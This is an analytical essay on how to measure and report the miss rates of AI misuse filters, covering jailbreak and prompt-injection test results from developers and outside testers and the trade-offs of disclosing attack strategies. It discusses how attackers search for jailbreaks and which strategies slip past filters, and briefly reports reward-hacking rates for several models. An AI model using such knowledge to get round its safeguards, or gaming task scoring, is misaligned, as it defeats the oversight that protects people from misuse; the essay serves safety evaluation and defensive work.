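A static test is better for comparing systems or strategies. Every model faces the same attacks, so a difference in success rates reflects the safeguards rather than the tester's persistence. The tester can calculate a rate and an interval for each strategy and repeat the test on the next version. On OpenAI's cyber evaluations, for example, GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% can be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%.

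But a fixed list of attacks becomes easier to pass as developers train against it, and the attacks may have been designed for an older system. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, and the best probe let through about 1.4%. Those attackers were trying to beat other filters, whereas someone facing the new probe could look for its particular weaknesses. The researchers recommend regular human testing because developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can fit their filters too closely to a limited set of cases. They also found that bugs in the software around a classifier could create effective jailbreaks, which a test of the classifier on stored exchanges would miss.

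An adaptive test comes closer to the true worst case than a static one because the tester can follow up on whatever seems to work. The advantage is probably greatest for the most robust systems, against which static attacks tend to stop making progress, as Timm and colleagues note.

However, it seldom yields a meaningful success rate. Suppose an attacker makes 999 failed attempts and then finds a method that works on every request. The success rate is 0.1% for the search and 100% for the method. Neither is a strategy's miss rate as a static test would measure it, because the attacker kept changing the strategy until it worked. Two systems also receive different attacks, so a difference in hours could come from the testers' luck or skill.

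Testers can combine the two by searching adaptively, then running the best attack they find, unchanged, on new requests. This gives a valid error rate and confidence interval for an attack that nobody would have included in advance. Timm and colleagues similarly recommend turning jailbreaks found by red-teamers into reusable templates for future tests. The rate is less useful for comparing developers, because an attack tuned to one system may fail on another that is just as weak against different attacks.

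## What developers and outside testers publish about frontier-model filters

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed list of attacks and against attackers that adapt, with its production filters turned off in both tests. The results show how well the model itself refuses harmful requests, but not how often the filters fail. Outside testers usually attack the whole product, so their results combine the effects of the filters and the model's refusals.

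### GPT-6 Astra without its filters

For the fixed test, OpenAI had attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. It then measured the share of these prompts each GPT model refused, with 95% intervals. Astra's 91.5% is its refusal rate for the cybersecurity prompts.

Every model received the same prompts, but the comparison favours the newest one. OpenAI had instructed the attacker models to get past earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expects lower refusal rates for those models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on a random tenth of all attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one about 90%. The rise from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra may therefore overstate the improvement.

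Half of the prompts in each evaluation came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A separate refusal rate for those prompts would show how well Astra resists an unfamiliar attacker. Readers can only work out from the pooled 91.5% that Astra refused between 83% and 100% of the held-out prompts, with 83% being the rate if all the failures were in that half.

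In the adaptive test, attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate" for different numbers of attempts. If an attacker gets ten attempts, for example, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all ten. Because this rate takes the worst case over attempts, it shows how the model holds up against a persistent attacker better than a single-attempt average does.

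Plotting this rate against the budget also shows whether the failures are concentrated on certain requests, because the rate falls more slowly when they are. But the curve doesn't identify the strategies behind the failures, since one very effective strategy could produce the same curve as twenty mediocre ones.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra refuses too much. Astra handled more harmful requests safely than earlier models did and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. These tests used different conversations from the jailbreak tests and again ran without system-level safeguards, so they don't provide a false alarm rate for the filters.

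### Monitor recall and OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI published a more direct measure of its filters earlier, in July 2025. Its system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, reported the recall of the monitors around the model. Unlike a refusal rate, recall measures the monitors alone, whether or not the model would have refused, but it is still an average over the attacks in the test.

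OpenAI's products have since become harder to describe with a single recall figure. A month later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router responds to the complexity of the conversation and to explicit instructions such as "think hard about this", so users can influence which model answers. If the two models have different error rates, an average weighted by ordinary traffic won't match the error rate for an attacker who steers requests to the weaker one.

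With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of two models in the family, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI also scans "certain conversations" and blocks unsafe answers in real time. The overall recall of such a scanner depends on the share of harmful conversations it scans. If it scanned 80% of them and caught 95% of those, it would catch 76% of all harmful conversations, but a test of the scanner alone would measure 95% recall.

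The filters and refusals may also be stricter for some users than for others. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. According to the system card as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a smaller group approved for a programme called Daybreak Red. The same model can therefore have at least three error rates on the same prompts, one each for default, flagged and approved users. The default rate matters most for an attacker with a new account, and the approved rate for one who steals an approved user's account.

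OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports results for one kind of attack with safeguards on. In an adaptive test, automated attackers tried to extract the reasoning that a model had generated while answering an earlier prompt. Competitors or criminals could use such reasoning to train their own model without the same safeguards. On average, 54.0% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards, compared with 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards.

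The drop is very large, but the model and the safeguards changed together, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. The 0.2% is also an average, so it could result from one method in 500 that works every time. In an adaptive test, attackers should in principle find such a method and reuse it, which would raise the average. Whether they do depends on how long each attacker can search and whether attackers share what they learn.

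The 0.2% also gives little information about misuse in biology or cybersecurity, although OpenAI describes the updated safeguards as closer to the ones it uses in those areas. The same generation of models that showed this improvement had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so a model can become much stronger against one kind of attack and weaker against another.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company decides whether a model can move from research to internal use and then to the public. At each stage, the company assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A refusal rate measured with the filters off, or the recall of one monitor, provides only part of the evidence needed for that assessment.

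### Anthropic's fallbacks and changing boundaries

When a filter triggers on Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data published by Anthropic, which show that more than 95% of sessions in ordinary use involve no such fallback.

This is a trigger rate, which counts correct and mistaken flags together. Because misuse is rare, most of the sessions with fallbacks are probably harmless. Anthropic may still regard many of those fallbacks as correct, because it restricts some requests that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on whether the tester judges fallbacks by the user's intention or by the developer's rules.

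The Fable 5 trigger rate is also hard to compare with the 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged for refusal, because the Fable 5 rate is per session and the Sonnet 4.5 rate is per exchange. If every session had 20 exchanges and each had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a filter, 4.9% of sessions would involve at least one fallback. A per-session rate about a hundred times the Sonnet 4.5 rate could therefore be only five times as high per exchange. The two models also have different filters and probably different users.

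Fallbacks complicate the attack success rate too. If the filter catches a harmful request and Opus 4.8 then answers it, the filter has worked, but the user has still received help from a less capable model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Claude Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. An answer from Fable 5 could therefore be much more dangerous than one from Opus 4.8, and a tester who counted both as successful attacks would miss the difference.

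According to Interconnects, users are notified when the filters for cybersecurity and biology trigger. This gives attackers some feedback, but it also lets outside testers count filter blocks separately from the model's refusals.

A developer can change a filter's miss rate without altering the filter, by redefining which requests count as harmful. Anthropic writes in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities at all access levels. The filters still block such searches of compiled programs, which attackers need more often.

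Suppose a test contains 100 cybersecurity requests, 40 of them about source code. A filter lets through all 40, plus 3 of the other 60. Under the old rule, which counts all 100 as harmful, it misses 43%. Under the new rule, which counts the 40 source code requests as harmless, it misses 3 of 60, or 5%. A reader who compared the two rates would think the filter had improved, when only the rule had changed. A developer can avoid this by scoring both versions of a filter under the same rule or by giving a separate rate for each kind of request.

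Anthropic says Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and that its refusal rate on harmless requests is among the lowest of any recent model. It assesses multi-turn conversations separately. This separates attacks by length, but multi-turn attacks can use many different strategies.

Anthropic also publishes evidence about its filters outside its system cards. One of its risk reports has separate sections on real-time classifiers, later monitoring, the bug bounty, the response to new jailbreaks and how jailbreaks are prioritized. Its research papers give further results, including some on Constitutional Classifiers++. To judge the filters around one model, a reader has to combine these sources and check that each result applies to the version in use.

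### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to bring together independent tests of different developers' models. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one on prompt injection, which means hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user.

According to iAfrica, attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. The weakest model, Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed 94.3% of the time. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker, so these figures are not miss rates for misuse filters, but the same method of reporting would work for jailbreaks.

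UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 15 attacks as different from one another, which would make the result a form of union coverage. If Gray Swan used the same 15 attacks in every scenario, no single attack could have succeeded against Argon in more than 2.3% of scenarios. Against Nemotron, the best attack must have succeeded in at least 6.3% of scenarios (94.3% / 15) and could have succeeded in as many as 94.3%. Low union coverage therefore means that no attack in the set works often, but high union coverage could come from one strong attack or many weak ones. If Gray Swan used a different selection of attacks in each scenario, these limits don't hold, because an attack that it rarely selected could have worked every time.

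The number of attempts affects how large the differences between models look. If single attacks succeed 20% of the time against one model and 40% against another, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds is 96.5% for the first model and more than 99.9% for the second. The two then look almost equally bad, although a single attack is twice as likely to succeed against the second.

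Gray Swan avoided this problem in an earlier test of Astra by reporting attack success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or use other tools. Within 15 attempts, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions showed a much larger improvement. On average, its models withstood 96.23% of attacks before Astra and 99.79% with Astra, so failures fell about 18-fold, compared with about threefold in Gray Swan's tests. The number of attempts explains little of the gap. If the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's results would correspond to a success rate per attempt of about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still only about a 3.5-fold drop.

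The choice of attacks is a more likely explanation. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to test it, while Gray Swan selected its attacks from public competitions. A model trained against one attacker will probably improve most against that attacker. The two tests also used different scenarios, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from training.

Small differences in the tracker deserve little weight. A tester would need roughly 90,000 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2.3% and 2.5%. iAfrica gives no interval for either rate, so there is no reason to rank Argon above Carbon. The gap between these rates and Nemotron's 94.3% is too large for any plausible error to explain.

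The tracker's more directly relevant finding, according to iAfrica, is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The outlet doesn't say how much they weaken or what kind of pressure Gray Swan applied.

A safeguard can appear to weaken over repeated tries even when its failure rate is constant. An attacker with a 5% chance on each try has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten tries, although the tenth try is no more likely to work than the first. The safeguard actually weakens if the chance on each try rises, perhaps because a long conversation makes a harmful request seem normal. To tell these cases apart, a tester can take the conversations that have not yet failed and measure how many fail at the next message.

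Suppose a safeguard fails at the first message in 5% of conversations, and at the tenth message in 20% of the conversations where it held for the first nine. The safeguard has become weaker, and limiting the length of conversations could help. If the rate stayed at 5%, a limit would achieve little, because the attacker could start a new conversation and have the same chance of success. A constant rate can also hide some weakening, because the conversations where the safeguard holds longest tend to involve requests that are harder to get through, so their failure rate would normally drop if the safeguard weren't weakening.

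Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, warned that attackers increasingly use long passages resembling code, which models treat as genuine instructions. A separate success rate for this strategy would show how serious the problem is.

The same press reports give rates of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring, for several other new models. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. These rates describe how models behave on ordinary tasks, so they are not evidence of how well a misuse filter stops a determined user.

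### Scale AI's average risk score

Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experienced human testers. The prompts cover three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal or financial activity. Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark doesn't include attacks that develop over a conversation.

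Testers wrote between four and seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, asking whether the answer contains particular harmful information. Three language models answer these questions, and the majority decides. The harm score for an answer is the percentage of questions with a "yes". The main result for each model, its average risk score, is the mean over all prompts:

average risk score = (1/n) × Σ_i (number of "yes" verdicts for prompt i / number of questions for prompt i) × 100

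This score is averaged first over the questions about each answer and then over the prompts. Suppose every prompt has five questions, each checking for one harmful detail. A model that gives one harmful detail in every answer scores 20, and so does a model that gives full harmful help on a fifth of the prompts and refuses the rest. If an attack counts as successful when the answer contains at least half of the details, the first model has an attack success rate of 0% and the second has a rate of 20%.

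The second average also combines the three domains. If they were equally large, a score of 20 could mean 20 in each, or 60 in one and zero in the others. It could also result from one kind of attack that nearly always works. Scale AI's leaderboard ranks models by this score and shows in brackets a separate score for refusing harmless requests.

The refusal score adds useful information because each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. The table gives some of the leaderboard's results for older models.

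| Model | Average risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in the table but refuses more than one in five harmless requests. o3 scores three points higher on risk but refuses about a third as many. Which model is better depends on the harm in question and how much inconvenience users will accept, and a ranking by risk alone doesn't account for either.

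Results for each pair could provide more information than two separate averages. If a system allows 20% of the harmful prompts and refuses 10% of the harmless ones, it could handle both prompts correctly in anywhere from 70% to 80% of pairs, depending on how often the two errors occur in the same pairs. A system that reacts mainly to the topic would tend to refuse both prompts in a pair or answer both. Counting how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs would show this directly.

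Scale AI gives a margin for each risk score. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, scored 20.22 ± 2.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking scored 20.52 ± 2.97, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them. Dividing the results into smaller groups would widen the margins. For a group containing a twentieth of the prompts, Muse Spark's margin would be about √20, or 4.5, times as wide, roughly ±12 points, if its answers varied as much within the group as overall. A margin that wide is too imprecise for comparing two similar strategies, but a strategy that scored 75 would still stand out clearly.

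### Common and missing breakdowns

The table below compares published results for ten combinations of system and test. The FAR.AI figures come from the company's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), which reports the combined number of universal jailbreaks from its random and expert searches.

| System and tester | Result | Filters | Split or worst case | Published with it |
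|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts refused | Off | By domain | 95% intervals |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Chance of withstanding every attempt, shown as a curve | Off | Worst case over attempts | Curves for earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio | 82.9% of requests marked for refusal were refused | On | One domain | 95.3% of harmless requests allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 8.5% of prompt injections succeed within 15 attempts | On | Worst case over attempts | 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
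| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | 0.2% average success in extracting reasoning | On | Average | 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | On | All traffic | Comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI | No universal jailbreaks | On | By attack variant and domain | Minimum cost of finding one |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan | 2.3% compromised within 15 attacks | Not stated | Worst case over attempts | 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon |
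| Muse Spark, Scale AI | Average risk score of 20.22 | Not stated | Average | Margin of ±2.76 |
| Grok 4.5, FAR.AI | 448 universal jailbreaks | On | By attack variant and domain | Average cost of finding one |

Developers and testers fairly often report results by harm domain, partly because developers organise their risk assessments that way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Reporting results over a number of attempts is also now established practice in tests of both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Of the testers in the table, only FAR.AI scores each attack variant separately, and its scores are for whole systems.

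None of the ten results is a filter's miss rate for a particular attack strategy. Developers can measure such rates, as Google DeepMind did for its probe, reporting five separate figures for different kinds of attack. Those figures come from a research paper about a method for building filters, and they may not apply to the filters around Gemini 4 Argon, a later model.

Testing with the filters off provides almost no information about the filters. Since Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts on its own, the whole system would fail on at most 8.5% of them, provided that adding filters doesn't make the model more compliant. The filters' miss rate on those prompts could still be anything from 0% to 100%. If a tester reran the prompts with the filters on and 1% succeeded, the filters would have missed 1 / 8.5, or 12%, of the attacks that the model didn't refuse. Their miss rate on the attacks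 that the model refused would still be unknown.

Results with the filters on are more informative, because every harmful answer that reaches the user must have got past them. SecureBio found that Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the biology requests that should have been refused, so the filters missed at least 17.1% by SecureBio's standard. Their miss rate could be much higher if the model itself refused many requests that the filters let through. It could be lower by OpenAI's standard, because OpenAI's policy may allow some requests that SecureBio counted as ones to refuse.

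Developers and outside testers rarely publish false alarm rates alongside attack results. SecureBio and Scale AI measured both false alarms and missed attacks, but their results cover the whole response, not the filter alone. For the other results, a reader can't tell whether a system improved by recognising attacks more accurately or by blocking more requests overall. The Fable 5 fallback rate shows how often the safeguards intervene, but not how many attacks they miss.

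Scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. If refusal rates differ from card to card, readers therefore cannot separate changes in the model from changes in how it was tested. The scores for older models within a single card are a better guide, though they may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI launched, and in Astra's case the choice of prompts favours the newest model.

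Comparisons between developers are harder still, because each usually tests its own models with its own prompts and graders. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests, including jailbreaking tests, on the other's public models. A shared test removes the differences in prompts and grading. To compare filters, they would also need to keep the filters on, record which layer blocked each request and use the same attack strategies on both systems.

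## What a report should contain and what it can safely disclose

A developer who already tests a filter against several strategies could publish a miss rate for each strategy with little extra work. The two tables below show what such a report might contain, using invented numbers for a filter against biological misuse, at one threshold, for users with ordinary accounts. The testers put the filter around a version of the model that never refuses, so every failure is a failure of the filter.

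### A model report

| Strategy | Prompts | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval | Harmful answers the grader overlooks | Held out from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 5% | No |
| Strategy 1 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 5% | No |
| Strategy 2 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% | 5% | No |
| Strategy 3 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 25% to 35% | 5% | Yes |
| Strategy 4 | 300 | 72 | 24% | 20% to 29% | 40% | Yes |

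The testers used the same 300 requests in every row and worded each prompt separately, so the intervals need no correction for shared templates. To measure the grader's errors, they switched the filter off and had people label answers until they found 100 harmful ones for each strategy.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean weighted by estimated traffic | 1.4% |
| Worst-strategy rate | 30% as graded (Strategy 3), 40% after correction (Strategy 4) |
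| Union coverage | 49% (147 of 300 requests) |
| False alarms at the same threshold | 0.1% of ordinary conversations (20 of 20,000), 4% of harmless biology questions (20 of 500) |
| Search effort | 400 hours by five outside testers who could adapt their attacks, 60,000 queries |

The counts let readers recalculate the rates and combine them in other ways. The intervals for Strategies 3 and 4 overlap, so readers can see that chance might have decided which one looks worse. The grader's errors matter more here than chance does. Assuming the grader never flags a harmless answer, correcting for the harmful answers it misses raises Strategy 4's rate to 40% but Strategy 3's only to 32%.

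The last column shows how well the filter detects unfamiliar attacks. The filter missed 24 of the 900 prompts (2.7%) whose attack types were in its training data and 162 of the 600 (27%) whose types were held out of training.

The traffic-weighted mean is useful for harms that add up with volume. It is 1.4% if 90% of harmful requests are plain, 6% use Strategy 1, 3% use Strategy 2 and 0.5% use each of the other two strategies. The worst-strategy rate applies to an attacker who has learned the best method, and union coverage applies to one who keeps switching methods. The false alarm rates show whether the developer got the low miss rates by blocking many legitimate biology requests.

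Readers need to know how much effort went into searching for attacks to judge how likely it is that a worse strategy remains undiscovered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* bases an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, on the estimated effort needed to evade the safeguards.

The developer would need a separate pair of tables for any group of users with different filters, such as approved researchers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing each major deployment configuration for this reason.

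### Whether the rates help attackers

If the developer replaced "Strategy 3" with its real name, attackers would know which strategy to try first. Someone who could carry out several strategies but couldn't compare them would save time and avoid some blocks. This is the most serious objection to reporting by strategy.

Naming a strategy helps an attacker more when the strategy would be hard to find without the report. An attacker who tried each of FAR.AI's 23 core strategies ten times would send 230 prompts. A strategy that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Someone with automated tools and many accounts can easily run this search, so the name saves them little work. It helps a novice who would lose their only account after a few blocked prompts much more, although they would still have to write a prompt that works.

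Replacing technique names with codes such as "Strategy 3" removes most of that help. In FAR.AI's public report, Timm and colleagues describe the general kinds of technique they tested, but use numbers instead of names in the charts that compare how much individual techniques raised the success rate. They sent an unredacted version to frontier developers before publication so that the developers could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request that version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

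Codes protect less when the list is short, because an attacker who guesses which five strategies the five codes stand for has only five to try. Row order can also reveal the strategy names if it matches the order of a published list, so developers should assign codes at random.

A developer can also wait until the filter has improved before naming a strategy. Computer security has long worked this way through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a clearing house for jailbreaks modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded in 1988. CERT/CC receives reports, arranges fixes among all affected vendors and publishes advisories afterwards, and no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. Gleave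 has experience of the problem and an interest in the proposal, because he heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

In the invented report, the developer might retrain the filter, test it against Strategy 3 with new prompts, and then publish the strategy's name with both results, such as 30% before retraining and 4% after. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests keeping specific vulnerabilities private until developers have patched them or until a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The guidance concerns tests of biological capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to filters.

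A jailbreak is harder to fix than most software bugs, though. A fix may be only partial, because a retrained filter can catch the tested prompts and still miss close variants. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI security are "doomed to fail", partly because it is unclear who owns a vulnerability. That seems too pessimistic for a miss rate, because a developer can define a fix in advance. For instance, it could require the upper end of the miss rate's interval to be below 5% on variants the developer has never seen. A strategy that works on several companies' models is a harder problem, because publishing its name remains dangerous until every affected company has dealt with it.

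Coordinated disclosure also requires vendors to have a channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper reports that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

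Existing channels can also prevent publication. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may not disclose even jailbreaks that have already been fixed unless the company consents. But under its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, anyone can submit a jailbreak without such an agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. If this works for cyberattacks, developers could probably allow publication of at least the miss rates and coded names for biology.

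A jailbreak report is more useful if it includes a rate. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that people who report a flaw also say how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts. A developer could then repeat the test and add the outsider's finding to the table as a new row.

### Who should see the full version

The Frontier Model Forum divides information into three tiers. The public gets the research question, general methods and main findings. A trusted network of government agencies, researchers, other developers and key vendors also gets detailed methods and results. Specific vulnerabilities go only to those who need them to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies. Under these rules, the coded table could arguably be public, while the list matching codes to names would go to very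 few people.

FAR.AI is more open than that in two respects. It offers the unredacted report to established researchers outside government and industry, and it names the weakest models on a public leaderboard. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, though its guidance on this is not entirely consistent. The Forum allows testers to name a model that is already public, but says they should withhold the name if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

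Naming a weak model helps attackers choose it, but it also warns customers and pressures the developer. If random search can find a universal jailbreak for the model for about $58, withholding its name probably provides very little protection. The argument for withholding the name is stronger when experts took weeks to find the weakness.

Every extra recipient also increases the chance of a leak. If each of 50 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking the names in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Developers can reduce the damage by giving most recipients the full results only after a fix, and by including working prompts only in the most restricted copies. A regulator judging whether a 30% miss rate is acceptable needs to understand the strategy but rarely needs a working prompt.

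### What readers lose when names are missing

Readers can't compare developers if they see only each developer's own codes for attack strategies. If one company reports a 30% error rate for its Strategy 3 and another reports 12% for its Strategy 7, the two strategies could be the same attack or different ones. A clearing house could solve this by keeping one private list of codes for all developers to use.

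Readers also can't tell whether the developer lowered the worst reported error rate by merging attack strategies. An outside reviewer with the full version could confirm that the developer had settled the list of strategies before the test.

A third loss is that readers can't check whether the developer left out an important strategy. The developer could fix this by publishing the names in alphabetical order, separately from the coded results. But the list could also help attackers, because a strategy missing from it may be one the filter has never been exposed to. Broad names reduce that risk but make the list less useful.

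Withholding the names of the attack strategies also hurts customers who build products on the model, because with the names they could add their own defences against the ones the filter stops least reliably. Developers could tell their largest customers privately, but they would probably leave out small companies.

How much secrecy is acceptable depends partly on what the developer claims. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims a model lacks a dangerous capability, so that outsiders can check the claim. Similarly, a developer who justifies launching a powerful model by saying its filters are strong should have to show more of the evidence than one who has found a weakness and is still fixing it.

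### Training against the listed strategies

If a developer has to publish a rate for each strategy, the obvious way to improve those rates is to train the classifier against the listed strategies. Suppose the developer in the example trains on Strategies 3 and 4 and reduces both rates to 2%. The worst-strategy rate falls from 30% to 5%, the rate for Strategy 2, but an unlisted strategy that got through 30% of the time may still do so.

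Training against listed attacks is valuable because attackers use them too. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards relies on this by asking developers to withstand a public set of common, accessible techniques and combinations of them. Timm and colleagues say developers can do so with defences already in use elsewhere. They state that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security, but that failing it shows better engineering could have prevented the weakness. A public list works well as a minimum requirement, but the result is misleading when a developer presents it as an estimate for all attacks.

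An outside tester could keep a private pool of 20 attack strategies so that some are always new to the developer. In each round, the tester would use five, give them to the developer for training, and add five new ones to the pool. The report would give the error rates for old and new strategies separately. If the filter missed 2% of attacks using old strategies and 25% of those using new ones in every round, readers would know that training was teaching it to catch particular strategies without improving its general ability.

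Rotation makes it harder to compare results over time, since a lower miss rate could mean the new strategies are weaker. The tester can check this by also running the previous version of the filter on the new strategies. If the old version misses 25% and the new one misses 15%, the filter has improved.

The held-out strategies are also hard to keep secret from the developer, who can log every prompt a tester sends. A strategy is therefore certain to be new only the first time the tester uses it. The developer can promise not to train on the tester's traffic, but readers have to trust that promise.

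A developer can report a coded rate, the sample size and the number of strategies in the pool without revealing any of the attacks. According to techUK (2024), the UK institute planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and to publish only selected results. This protects the test, but outsiders then can't judge whether the test was any good.

### The penalty for searching hard

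Publishing worst-case rates can also penalise the developers who look hardest for weaknesses. Suppose one company's testers search for 20 hours and find a strategy with a 12% miss rate, while another's search for 400 hours and find one with a 35% miss rate. A reader who ranks the companies by these rates will prefer the first, even though its filter may be weaker. Both companies then have a reason to search less next time.

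Developers already have poor incentives, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They grade the severity of reported jailbreaks by criteria they often don't publish, and acknowledging a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. A table showing a 35% miss rate could also help plaintiffs prove negligence, and legal scholars have warned that a company may avoid documenting risks for this reason.

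Stating the effort partly solves this, but it works better if the developer reports the highest rate found at several points in the search. The second company might report 6% after 20 hours, 15% after 100 and 35% after 400. Readers could then compare its 6% with the first company's 12% at the same effort, and see that nobody knows what the first company would have found with another 380 hours. The comparison is still rough, because one team may find as much in 20 hours as another does in 100.

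Comparisons between developers are fairer when outside testers spend the same time on each system. These testers need good access. SecureBio asks for versions of a model as close as possible to the planned release, including its safeguards, and for versions without filters or safety training. With both, a tester can find out whether the filter or the model stopped an attack. SecureBio has also published reports on its tests independently of the developers, which makes it harder for a company to leave out an unwelcome result.

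Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be able to appeal disputed severity ratings to an independent expert. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish the number of such decisions. They also want statistics on how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. A company that searched hard, found many weaknesses and fixed them within days would look good on that measure, which would offset some of the penalty for finding them.

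None of this removes the incentive completely. Customers and journalists like a single number, and 35% looks bad whatever is reported with it. The most reliable solution is probably to require every developer to carry out a minimum search, so that nobody gains by doing less.

### What guidance asks for

Existing guidance on safeguards contains many parts of the model report but doesn't put them together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for developers:

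1. State what the safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they have to withstand.
2. List the safeguards and explain how they will stay effective.
3. Gather evidence that they are good enough, for example from human attackers, fixed test sets or automated attacks.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions where necessary. An error rate for each attack strategy would fit into the third step, though it isn't one of the steps itself.

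Developers may already have some of the data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how its members test safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests help them locate a weak component, while combined tests can reveal failures that occur only when components interact. A developer who does both can measure a filter's own miss rate and the attack success rate of the whole system.

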